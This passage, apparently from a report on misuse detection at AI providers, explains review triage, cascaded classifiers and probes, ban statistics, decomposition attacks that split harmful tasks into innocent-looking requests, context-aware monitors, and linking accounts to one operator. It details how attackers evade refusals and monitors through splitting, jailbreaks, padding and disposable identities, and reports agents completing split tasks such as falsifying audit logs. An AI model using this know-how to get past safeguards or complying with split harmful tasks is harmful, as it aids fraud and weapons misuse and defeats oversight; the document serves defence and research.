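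Finally, reviewers can judge related cases together. Software can cluster cases by account details or request content. If it put all 5,000 decoys in one cluster and a reviewer spent an hour on it, the provider would save about 416 hours of work. But one decision would then apply to thousands of accounts. If 1% of them belong to honest customers, banning the whole cluster would wrongly ban 50 people. An operator could also hide one serious request among the crude ones, and a reviewer who read a random 20 of the 5,000 cases would have a 0.4% chance of seeing it. Before anyone closes a large cluster, the provider should run a stronger automated check on every case in it and send the unusual ones to a person for separate review.

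### What marks a high-risk account

Ranking accounts requires some idea of what a dangerous one looks like. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for signs of danger in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the actor, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. The researchers added the ratings instead of multiplying them so that someone with working malware but no known victim would still receive a meaningful score.

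Several features that investigators often rely on were poor guides to risk. The number of techniques an actor used had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. Whether people used the chat interface, the API or a coding agent made no detectable difference.

The type of help actors wanted was more informative. Two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and high-risk and low-risk actors did this kind of preparation about equally often. High-risk actors were more likely to want help inside a network they had already broken into. The strongest sign of high risk was lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with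 46.8 for all accounts.

The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors did. It stood out for how far it had automated its attacks. Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous actors are not always the most conspicuous or prolific. A provider that ranked accounts by their number of flags could have placed this group in the middle of the review queue.

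The study is a limited guide to triage. It covers only banned accounts that investigators knew a lot about, so it can't show how often honest security testers ask for the same help. If they ask often, a queue that put lateral movement first might fill up with professionals hired to test companies' defences. The scoring system also gives particular weight to activities such as lateral movement, which probably produces part of the association. Lateral movement is still a good reason to move a case up the queue, but 778 of the 832 accounts did not use Claude for it, so its absence doesn't justify closing a case.

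These signs may also become less useful. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the researchers also saw less-skilled actors asking for help with live attacks. If such requests become normal, they will no longer distinguish the most dangerous accounts.

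### Putting cheap checks before costly ones

A second automated check can reduce the load far more than a higher threshold. Suppose the provider in the example runs a slower check, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, on the 10,080 flagged cases. It passes on 72 harmful cases and 100 harmless ones. The provider then needs two reviewers instead of 105, and precision rises from under 1% to 42%, but the provider misses eight more harmful conversations.

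*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI-driven security testing, gives the general formula. Each check multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by the check's likelihood ratio, which is its recall divided by its false-positive rate. In the example, the odds start at about 1 to 100,000. The first check multiplies them by 800 and the second by 90, which gives 72 to 100.

The formula holds only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the second check repeated the first one's verdict half the time, more than 5,000 false alarms would remain and the provider would need 54 reviewers. If the two always made the same mistakes, the second check would add only delay. *Agentic Security* warns that shared mistakes are a common problem when both checks use the same family of models with different prompts.

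Linear probes have an advantage here because they do not use the text as input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. In a month of live use ending on 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The whole system used about a fortieth of the computing needed to run a single large classifier on all traffic. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found one serious weakness.

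The first check has to be extremely cheap because it runs on everything. In an earlier Anthropic design, the first stage was a language model about a third of the size of the second. Only about 10% of traffic reached the second stage, so the smaller model still accounted for 77% of the cost.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a different arrangement for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The system uses the probe's result when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. In tests, sending about 8% of cases to the language model produced fewer errors than either check alone, although the margins of error were wide. A similar arrangement cost about a fiftieth as much as using the language model for everything.

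Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. This matters for dilution because averaging scores over thousands of harmless words can hide a short harmful passage. They got better results by using the highest scores in the text instead of an average. None of their methods did much to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

The most recent test comes from Reflection AI, an American AI developer. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from sessions with AI agents. They compared it with several language models that read the text, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, or at most 1% in a stricter setting.

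| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful passages detected, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions detected, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmful sessions detected, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged, 5% setting | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged, 1% setting | 0.09% | 0.00% |

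The large difference in the first row matters most for a system that interrupts the model mid-session. Reviewers usually judge whole sessions, and at the 5% setting the two monitors found almost the same share of harmful sessions. The probe also raised more false alarms on ordinary coding. If it flagged 0.56% of 10 million harmless conversations, the provider would need 583 reviewers to read the flagged conversations. The 1% setting would reduce this to about 94 reviewers. At that setting the probe clearly outperforms Kimi K3, but it misses a fifth of the harmful sessions. On sessions from real deployments, it misses more than a quarter of the harmful ones.

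The comparison may favour the probe. An AI judge labelled both the training and the test sessions, so the probe could have learned that judge's interpretation of the rules, while Kimi K3 received only a prompt. Kimi K3 also judged each coding session as a whole, while the probe scored every token. The results still support using a probe as the first check, particularly because running it on an extra processor reduced the system's output by only 0.6%.

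A language model can also make the last check before a person sees the case. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this in network security. The paper measures detection at the number of alerts that analysts have time to handle, which is a sensible way for any provider to compare monitors. A system with a Gemini model at the end kept 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and 57% in new test environments. The paper credits a fixed policy that limits which alerts the model may dismiss. These limits matter because attackers can influence what the model reads, and the paper cites research in which they planted instructions in logs that a model would later analyse.

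Layers are useful only if they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms. An internal setting had turned off blocking and logging, so nothing from about 133 million exchanges reached any review process. Reviewers had no reason to notice, since a missing layer only shortens their queue. A provider can guard against this by regularly sending test cases through every route into its service and checking that they reach the queue.

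### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic's published figures give a rough idea of large-scale enforcement. They begin with *Platform Security* (2025), which covers the second half of 2024.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Grounds for a ban that Anthropic lists |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | Usage Policy |
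| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | Usage Policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | Usage Policy, terms of service, supported regions |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | Usage Policy, terms of service, supported regions |

From late 2025 to early 2026, appeals grew about as fast as bans, going from 3.6% to 3.5% of total bans. The number of overturned bans rose about 25-fold, and the rate at which Anthropic reversed bans rose from about 1.2 to 3.7 per 1,000.

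Anthropic expanded its list of grounds for bans in the report for late 2025. Until then it had mentioned only its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models. The later totals may therefore include types of ban that the earlier ones left out, so comparisons across that point are unreliable. The change does not explain the jump in 2026, because Anthropic used the same list for the last two periods. But the company does not say how many bans were made on each ground, so the mix could still have changed a great deal.

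The figures also don't show how many people or operators Anthropic banned. One proxy service with 20,000 accounts can add 20,000 to the total, and more each time it replaces them. Growth in the number of customers would also increase bans, but the figures don't include the number of users. Anthropic's reports of suspected child sexual abuse material tripled between the same two periods, from 5,005 to 15,079, and most of the recent ones came from matching uploads to known images. Bans rose much more than these reports, which suggests that growth in use was not the only cause, though the two kinds of enforcement may not grow at the same rate.

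The 10.6% is the share of appeals that led to a reversal, and about 96% of bans did not lead to an appeal. Operators with many throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, while honest customers have more, so the error rate among all bans could be much lower. But some honest customers will have given up or moved to a competitor instead of appealing. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the known errors come to about 0.4% of bans. Some of the appeals and reversals may concern accounts that Anthropic banned in an earlier period.

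The totals suggest that software makes most of the decisions. Spending five minutes on each banned account would have taken about 650 reviewers every day in early 2026. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) attributes detection and enforcement to classifiers based on Claude, and its overview gives no number of human reviewers. At five minutes each, 23 people could have handled the appeals, although reviewing an appeal fairly probably takes longer.

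Anthropic does not report how long appeals take or how many are waiting. An undecided appeal counts towards the total but cannot count as an overturned ban. If its staff had fallen behind by the end of June, the 10.6% would be lower than the true success rate.

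## Watching one account for harm split into harmless-looking requests

When an operator splits a harmful task but sends every piece from one account, the account's history contains all the evidence. The provider still has to decide which parts of that history a monitor should read. (Spreading the pieces over many accounts makes the problem harder and calls for other methods.)

In January 2025 a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain rounds of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to press reports that Brown and colleagues cite in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. A sport shooter might ask the first two questions, and a family planning a celebration might ask the third.

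A monitor that reads only the current message must treat identical messages the same way, whoever sent them. If it blocks the ammunition question, it also blocks sport shooters who ask it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better classification of the current request cannot remove this ambiguity.

### How splitting defeats single-message checks

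*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a division of labour that later researchers have adopted. A weak model without safeguards breaks up the task and assembles the result, while a stronger, safer model solves the difficult pieces that look innocent. In tests that included writing hacking scripts, the combination succeeded more often than either model did alone.

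Current AI agents refuse far fewer harmful tasks when the tasks are split into subtasks. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks such as falsifying audit records or altering invoices. They gave each task to seven agents, once as a whole and once as a series of about six subtasks, and cleared the conversation after each subtask. Six of the agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88–96% of the whole tasks but refused any subtask in only 6–17% of the split ones. These six agents fully completed at most 3% of the whole tasks, compared with 43–68% of the split ones. Split tasks that failed usually did so because the agent made a mistake, not because it refused.

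Adding a separate safety classifier would have made little difference. Three classifiers that saw each subtask without the others labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign. The researchers checked 150 subtasks themselves and agreed with each classifier at least 94% of the time. An agent will readily insert a row into a database, but it may refuse to insert a backdated row into an audit log. The model that split the tasks therefore separated each action from the details that made it harmful.

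The action and the details still had to be combined, and in DecompBench this happened in the agent's working files, which remained when the researchers cleared the conversation. A provider that hosts an agent's workspace might be able to trace a harmful detail through those files, although Kothamasu and colleagues did not test such a monitor.

Occasional refusals don't solve the problem either. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each of 600 harmful aims into five neutral-sounding questions. GPT-5.2 refused 2% of the questions outright and partly refused another 19%, but another model could still combine useful material from the partial answers. Within two families of open models, the larger models' answers tended to add up to more harmful help. Splitting may therefore become more useful to attackers as models improve, even if the models refuse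 direct requests just as often.

### The covert-misuse benchmark

To measure how much splitting helps an attacker, researchers need questions that a weak model can't answer and that a strong model refuses to answer. Strong models were willing to answer the questions in existing tests. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

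They therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones and applied three filters:

- Three strong models that were willing to answer had to agree on the answer, which stood in for an expert's check.
- A safety-trained Claude model had to refuse the question.
- Two weaker models had to get it wrong in at least four of five attempts.

Of 4,800 candidates, 4,042 passed the first filter and 1,227 passed the second. The third left 50 biology questions. (An appendix describes three rounds with 7,500 candidates in total.) The researchers also produced 15 cybersecurity questions, for which splitting helped less.

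The next table gives the share of the 50 biology questions that an attacker with a small open model answered correctly. Each attack could call the strong model up to 12 times per question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into sub-questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
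| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Splitting beat the best jailbreak by a wide margin on GPT-5, which refused nearly every direct question but answered 48% of the sub-questions. Jailbreaks worked better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which refused less. Splitting lowered the attacker's accuracy on ordinary WMDP questions, which the strong model would answer anyway.

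The gain depends on how capable the attacker's own model is. An attacker using Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, scored 73% without help and gained nothing from GPT-5. The benchmark is also small, and agreement among three models doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. The results are good evidence that splitting requests gets around refusals, but weak evidence of how much real-world harm follows.

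Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could tell sub-questions derived from the refused questions apart from those derived from ordinary WMDP questions. They report the results as AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks without special training. Training it on a fifth of the attacker's prompts raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. This setup favoured the defender, who would not normally have that many of the attacker's prompts.

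On the other hand, the harmless items were unusually hard to distinguish from the attacks, because they also came from questions about hazardous biology. Recipes and holiday plans would be easier to distinguish. The result is therefore a better guide to how the detector would treat honest biologists, the customers it would be most likely to flag by mistake, than to how it would treat customers in general.

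### Choosing what to remember

The simplest way to add context is a rolling window, in which the monitor rereads the last *k* messages whenever a new one arrives. An operator can defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the earlier evidence out of the window. Brown and colleagues propose a suspicion buffer, which keeps the *m* most suspicious messages the account has ever sent. A stronger model then reads them together.

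An invented example based on the job-application fraud shows the difference. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the single-message monitor flags anything above 70.

| Request | Subject | Score |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Tailor a résumé to a programming job | 15 |
| 2 | Convert a recipe to metric units | 1 |
| 3 | Explain a tax form | 4 |
| 4 | Write a different work history for the same job under another name | 40 |
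| 5 | Plan a birthday party | 1 |
| 6 | Correct a spreadsheet formula | 3 |
| 7 | Make a company laptop appear to be in another country | 55 |
| 8 | Summarise a football report | 1 |
| 9 | Suggest a film | 1 |
| 10 | Write a thank-you note | 2 |

The single-message monitor flags nothing. A rolling window of three messages never contains more than one of the three requests that matter, and by request 10 it contains only the football report, the film and the thank-you note. A suspicion buffer of three holds all three (requests 1, 4 and 7) from request 7 onwards. Read together, they give good reason to suspect a false identity and a hidden location.

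Brown and colleagues tested a buffer of 30 messages on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. With Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, the AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single requests to 0.86 when judging users by their buffers. With Llama Guard, a much smaller, specially trained model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The buffer therefore seems to need a model that can connect several requests.

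An AUC of 0.86 is still far below what a provider needs. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC would catch about 21% of harmful users while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones, and about 6% while wrongly flagging 0.1%.

Padding also continued to cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues set the detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases and varied the share of an attacker's requests that were harmful.

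| Harmful share of requests | Precision, single messages | Precision, suspicion buffer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 0.0% | 17.4% |

The buffer's precision looks stable, but even in the best row more than four out of five flags were wrong. (The paper labels this wrong share a false-positive rate, but it is simply 100% minus the precision.)

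The results in the lower rows are also questionable. If one request in 4,000 is harmful, a history of 400 requests has less than a 10% chance of containing a harmful one, so no detector could catch 90% of these attackers from what they wrote. Unless this test used much longer histories, the precision in those rows probably reflects little more than the share of attackers among the simulated users, which is about what a detector would achieve by flagging almost everyone.

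The buffer works only if harmful pieces usually look more suspicious than the rest of the account's traffic. This assumption is weakest for large, busy accounts. If 1% of an honest customer's requests look somewhat suspicious, 3,000 requests are enough to fill a buffer of 30. A security company could fill it within days. A provider should compare an account with others of similar size and business, or start a fresh buffer for each project or period, though that would lose some old evidence.

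Liao and colleagues propose searching an account's history for requests with the same aim as the current one. In their harmless example, someone building a robot might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary search tool would not connect these questions because they have few words in common. The researchers trained a small model to match requests by aim, and a safety classifier then read the current request together with the matches. The small model found related requests better than much larger general-purpose search models, even for aims absent from its training data.

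This method can recover a piece that looked too innocent to enter a suspicion buffer. But it starts from the current request, so a search from the thank-you note in the example might find nothing of interest. A provider could combine the two methods by searching for matches to each request in the buffer.

Rereading the whole history avoids having to choose, but it takes much more computation. For an account with 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each, a single-message monitor reads 100,000 tokens, while a monitor that rereads everything after each new message reads about 5 million. A window or buffer of 30 messages reduces this to about 2.6 million. A buffer can reduce computation further because its contents change less often than a window's, so the provider can reuse earlier computation. The provider could also call the stronger model only when a new message enters the buffer.

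Giving a monitor more history doesn't always help. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

### Judging the agent's actions

In *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that judged the whole sequence of requests each time a new one arrived. Their data set, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks. The approach worked well even with cheap models, although random harmless subtasks made the harm harder to recognise.

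Pramod and colleagues turned the agent tasks from this data set into full transcripts, including the agent's replies and tool use. They added cases of prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email. The resulting benchmark has 6,219 transcripts.

The researchers also marked when the harm began and ended. In one transcript, the user asks for an email that would trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords. At message 14 the agent drafts the email, at message 25 it commits to sending it, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor gets credit for timing only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68.

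The next table gives the results for four monitors based on Google's Gemma 4. The recall and timing columns are for a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUC, split tasks | Recall, split tasks | First flag at the right time | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent's current message, read alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| All tasks so far, from the whole history | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
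| Agent's current action, in light of the whole history | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Suspicious quotations picked from the history | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |

A monitor that judges the agent's actions catches split tasks almost as well as one that judges the conversation's content, and it is much better at catching prompt injection. Every injection transcript contains the malicious instruction, even when the agent ignores it, so a monitor that judges content can't tell whether the injection succeeded. The agent's harmful action may look the same in a split task and an injection, but the account holder is the culprit in the first and the victim in the second, so the provider should trace where the instruction came from before banning the account.

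The poor timing scores are less damaging than they look, because almost all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email or searching for a target's credentials, two concerned steps that were already harmful, and one was a plain mistake. An early flag is a nuisance if it interrupts an agent doing legitimate work, but it is useful to a reviewer investigating an account.

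The monitor that judged all the tasks also lost credit because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it. Correcting for this raised its timing score from 17% to 41%. The table uses the best threshold for each score, chosen after the fact. With a threshold fixed in advance, the score fell from 50% to 38% for the monitor that used quotations, and from 43% to 21% for the one that judged the current action.

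The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent had refused. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of transcripts that ended with a refusal at the first harmful step, on most models. Those that judged all the tasks usually flagged more than 80%, and tended to treat the refusal itself as a sign of guilt. Such an account may deserve attention, but a provider with a full queue should review these cases after those in which the agent complied.

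The false-positive rate is a bigger obstacle than timing. At a rate of 10%, the service in the earlier staffing example would send a million harmless conversations a day for review and need more than 10,000 reviewers. Pramod and colleagues also tried a limit of 2%, but no threshold met it for five of the six combinations of monitor and attack they checked with Gemma, because too many harmless transcripts received the highest possible score. These monitors could serve as one stage in a cascade, but the conversations they flag could not go directly to human reviewers.

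A monitor reading one message at a time reached 0.904 here, while Llama Guard reached only 0.60 on DecompBench, because the attacker hid the harm less thoroughly in the 2026 transcripts. Many of them contain an openly harmful step, such as sending the deceptive email, and one such step is enough to give the whole transcript a high score. In DecompBench, hardly any single piece looked harmful. A provider that tests its monitor only on crudely split tasks will overestimate its recall.

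The 2026 test also used little padding, with a harmless request in about half the gaps between harmful ones. This padding reduced recall by at most five percentage points, but that is weak evidence about an operator who sends hundreds of harmless requests for each harmful one. The transcripts were also synthetic, with Gemma writing all the agents' messages and simulating the tools, though the whole-history monitors also beat the single-message one on split tasks with eight other models. Language models marked where the harm began, and when a different model repeated this on 40 transcripts, it chose the same message in only 67.5% of them.

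### What honest customers lose

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* that even a perfect monitor would have to refuse some useful answers if a provider wants to guarantee that nobody can infer dangerous knowledge from a collection of safe answers.

They measure the danger by how much more confident an attacker becomes in the right answer to a forbidden question. If the attacker's confidence rises from *p* to *r*, the leakage is *r* × log(*r*/*p*). A rise from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of about 2, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still has little confidence in the answer.

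In an experiment with 744 questions that safety classifiers had flagged as dangerous, small attacking models got more information and set off the filters less often when they split the questions up than when they used a standard jailbreak.

The theory then covers a safeguard that limits the leakage from each answer to a small amount, ε. If the answers are independent, given what the attacker already believes, *k* answers can leak at most *k* × ε. To keep the total from 100 answers to at most 1, a provider must therefore limit each answer to 0.01. If the answers are not independent, the limit on the total has an extra term.

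The same limit applies to honest customers. Glukhov and colleagues prove that what they can learn from an answer is at most ε plus an amount that depends mainly on how separate their question is from the forbidden one. Someone asking about bread loses nothing noticeable, but a vaccine researcher whose question is nearly the same as an attacker's may learn little more than ε. Since ε shrinks as the number of answers grows, protection against patient attackers most restricts the experts who work closest to the danger.

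The proof treats the attacker's conversations as independent, so the safeguard can't take earlier answers into account. A provider watching one account can track those answers, so it doesn't have to ration every answer in advance. If a harmful task needs four pieces of information, the provider can freely give any customer three of them and refuse only the fourth, so a customer who needs just one never notices the safeguard.

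Sun and colleagues show why this memory matters. They collected 91 harmful tasks, made up of 365 pieces, and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. In their tests, the attacker could use identities that the provider could not link. None of the ten defences stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of the harmless requests for those pieces or more than 0.5% of unrelated traffic. One defence failed even with an exact list of which piece each request would supply, because it did not know which requests belonged together.

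Their mathematical analysis gives more reason for hope in one case. If honest customers ask for the pieces from long-standing, recognisable accounts and the attacker uses new ones, a provider can treat new accounts more strictly with little effect on honest customers. This works only against an attacker who doesn't retry, because one who does learns from each refusal what will get through.

For a single account, the trade-off is much milder than the theory suggests, but it doesn't disappear. Some honest customers do collect all the pieces of a harmful task, such as a company that tests its clients' defences or a laboratory that studies a dangerous virus, though Sun and colleagues assume that none do. A monitor that keeps track of an account's earlier requests burdens these few customers but not the many who need only one piece. A provider may be able to verify those few customers and give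 them wider access.

The trade-off also matters less when the provider's own agent would do the harm. An agent that refuses to falsify an audit log withholds no knowledge from anyone. Glukhov and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to subjects such as biology and chemistry, where the answer itself is dangerous. Even there, a provider can't use it to work out how many honest requests to refuse, because the calculation requires knowing what every possible attacker already believes.

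## Linking accounts to a single operator

A monitor that follows one account's history has to start again whenever the operator switches accounts. Even the suspicion buffer that Brown and colleagues tested depends on each user keeping a stable account or identifier. Comparing requests from different accounts can help connect them, but much of the evidence that they share an operator is in records a provider can examine without reading any requests.

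### Signals outside the content

| Signal | What the provider compares | Innocent reasons for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Cards, billing names and addresses | An employer or parent pays for several people |
| Network address | The internet (IP) addresses that accounts connect from | An office, university or mobile network serves many people |
| Registration | Email domains, sign-up times, account types | A class or a company signs up together |
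| Request metadata | Technical details that software sends with each request | Many customers use the same popular tool |
| Timing | When requests arrive and answers finish | A company spreads one job over several accounts |

Anthropic's two 2026 disclosures about distillation give some idea of which signals investigators use. Its February account of DeepSeek added to the network addresses and request metadata mentioned earlier by citing shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that the operators were balancing their traffic across accounts. Besides linking accounts, the metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, investigators compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

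Registration details played a smaller part in that disclosure. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the routes fraudulent accounts used most.

The September report is vaguer. In it, Anthropic says it uses metadata and "signals of irregular activity" to find accounts that belong to proxy services, then tries to attribute the activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. The report doesn't say how much payment data or timing contributed. Neither disclosure says how many accounts each signal linked or how many links were wrong.

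According to the September report, Alibaba's operators obscured their first pool of accounts with residential proxies (which route traffic through home internet connections), disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. These weaken the network, registration and payment signals respectively. Investigators of cryptocurrency fraud face a similar problem. *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) reports that financial links are effective when wallets share funding, but that a coordinated group can look unconnected once its money has passed through exchanges or other intermediaries. The lack of a shared card is therefore weak evidence that two accounts are unrelated.

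### Why one party can pose as many

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied networks of computers that know each other only through messages. He proved that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that no large system could meet.

His argument starts from the only direct way to show that two identities belong to different parties, which is to have them do something that one party could not do alone. A computer could, for example, require every newcomer to solve a difficult puzzle within a minute. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and obtain 50 identities. The computer must also test everyone at once, or the attacker can reuse the same machines for one puzzle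 after another and collect identities without limit.

Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't prevent false identities. If a newcomer needs three vouchers, three colluding attackers can admit as many false identities as they like. Even a single weak attacker can gain extra identities if members test newcomers at different times.

An AI provider controls its own service, unlike the members of Douceur's network, but it can't see who is behind an account. It relies on banks, email services and internet companies to make identities scarce, though they often haven't promised to do so. Douceur warned about this kind of dependence, using the example of a storage system that identified computers partly by their IP addresses and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. A proposed privacy feature for IP addresses would have undermined the system, although the feature's designers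 had nothing to do with storage. Virtual cards undermine a provider that treats each card as a separate customer in much the same way.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. But in practice someone has to check, manually or in person, that each person gets only one certificate, and stolen certificates have to be found and cancelled. Most services instead make extra accounts harder to create, for instance through identity checks, and estimate which accounts belong to the same operator.

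### Older methods from social networks

Social networks faced this problem long before AI companies did, and two of their methods are still useful reference points. SybilRank (2012) analyses friendships, and SynchroTrap (2014) analyses synchronised actions. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) classes both families of methods as classical.

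Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed SybilRank for networks in which both people must agree to a friendship. It works as follows:

1. Staff inspect a small number of accounts and divide a fixed amount of "trust" among those that are real.
2. In each round, every account passes all its trust to its friends in equal shares and receives trust from them.
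3. The process stops after a few rounds, before the trust has spread evenly.
4. The software divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the results.
5. Staff inspect accounts from the bottom of the ranking upwards.

The method assumes fake accounts have few real friends, so little trust reaches them in the early rounds. In the paper's small example, five real accounts and four fake ones share 648 units of trust. After four rounds, the real accounts still have 550. After more than 50 rounds, the difference would disappear.

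Cao and colleagues tried SybilRank on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that users reported. Staff would need an estimated 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes with the ranking, and about 10,300 hours with user reports. Higher up the list, the share of fakes fell to about 50% and then 10%, because some fakes had made friends with real users. A later system, Íntegro, tried to predict which real users would accept friend requests from fakes. Boshmaf (2016) reported that it was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank on the same network.

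AI services have no friendships between users to analyse. A provider could link accounts that share a card or an IP address, but it can't safely trust an account just because it is linked to a trusted one. Anyone can share an IP address with an honest customer by using the same public network, whereas a friendship shows that a real person accepted someone.

SynchroTrap is easier to adapt because it needs only a record of actions. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) reasoned that attackers have a limited number of machines and often work to a deadline, so their accounts tend to act at about the same time. The software records the account, the time and a "constraint" for each action, such as the IP address it came from or the page it promoted. Two actions match if they have the same constraint and happen within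 a set period of each other, such as an hour.

The software then compares pairs of accounts by their actions over a week. If one account took ten actions and another took eight, with six in common, they took 12 distinct actions between them and their similarity is 6/12, or 0.5. The software connects every pair whose similarity is above a chosen threshold and treats each connected group as a cluster. Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than about 200 accounts, since almost every account in the larger ones proved to be malicious. In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, and security staff confirmed at least 99% of the samples they checked for each type of activity.

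An operator can respond by spreading actions over more time or more addresses. Cao and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how many accounts could use one address without detection, but it has little practical value because, with one-hour periods over a week, it exceeds 10⁴⁹ accounts. The method would also miss operators with fewer accounts than its minimum cluster size, which Zhipu's rotation through 273 accounts would only just have met.

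### Timing links between AI accounts

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses timing to link accounts on AI services. The method uses only the time each request arrived and the time its answer finished. It looks for traces of the dispatcher, the part of an operator's software that decides which account sends the next request.

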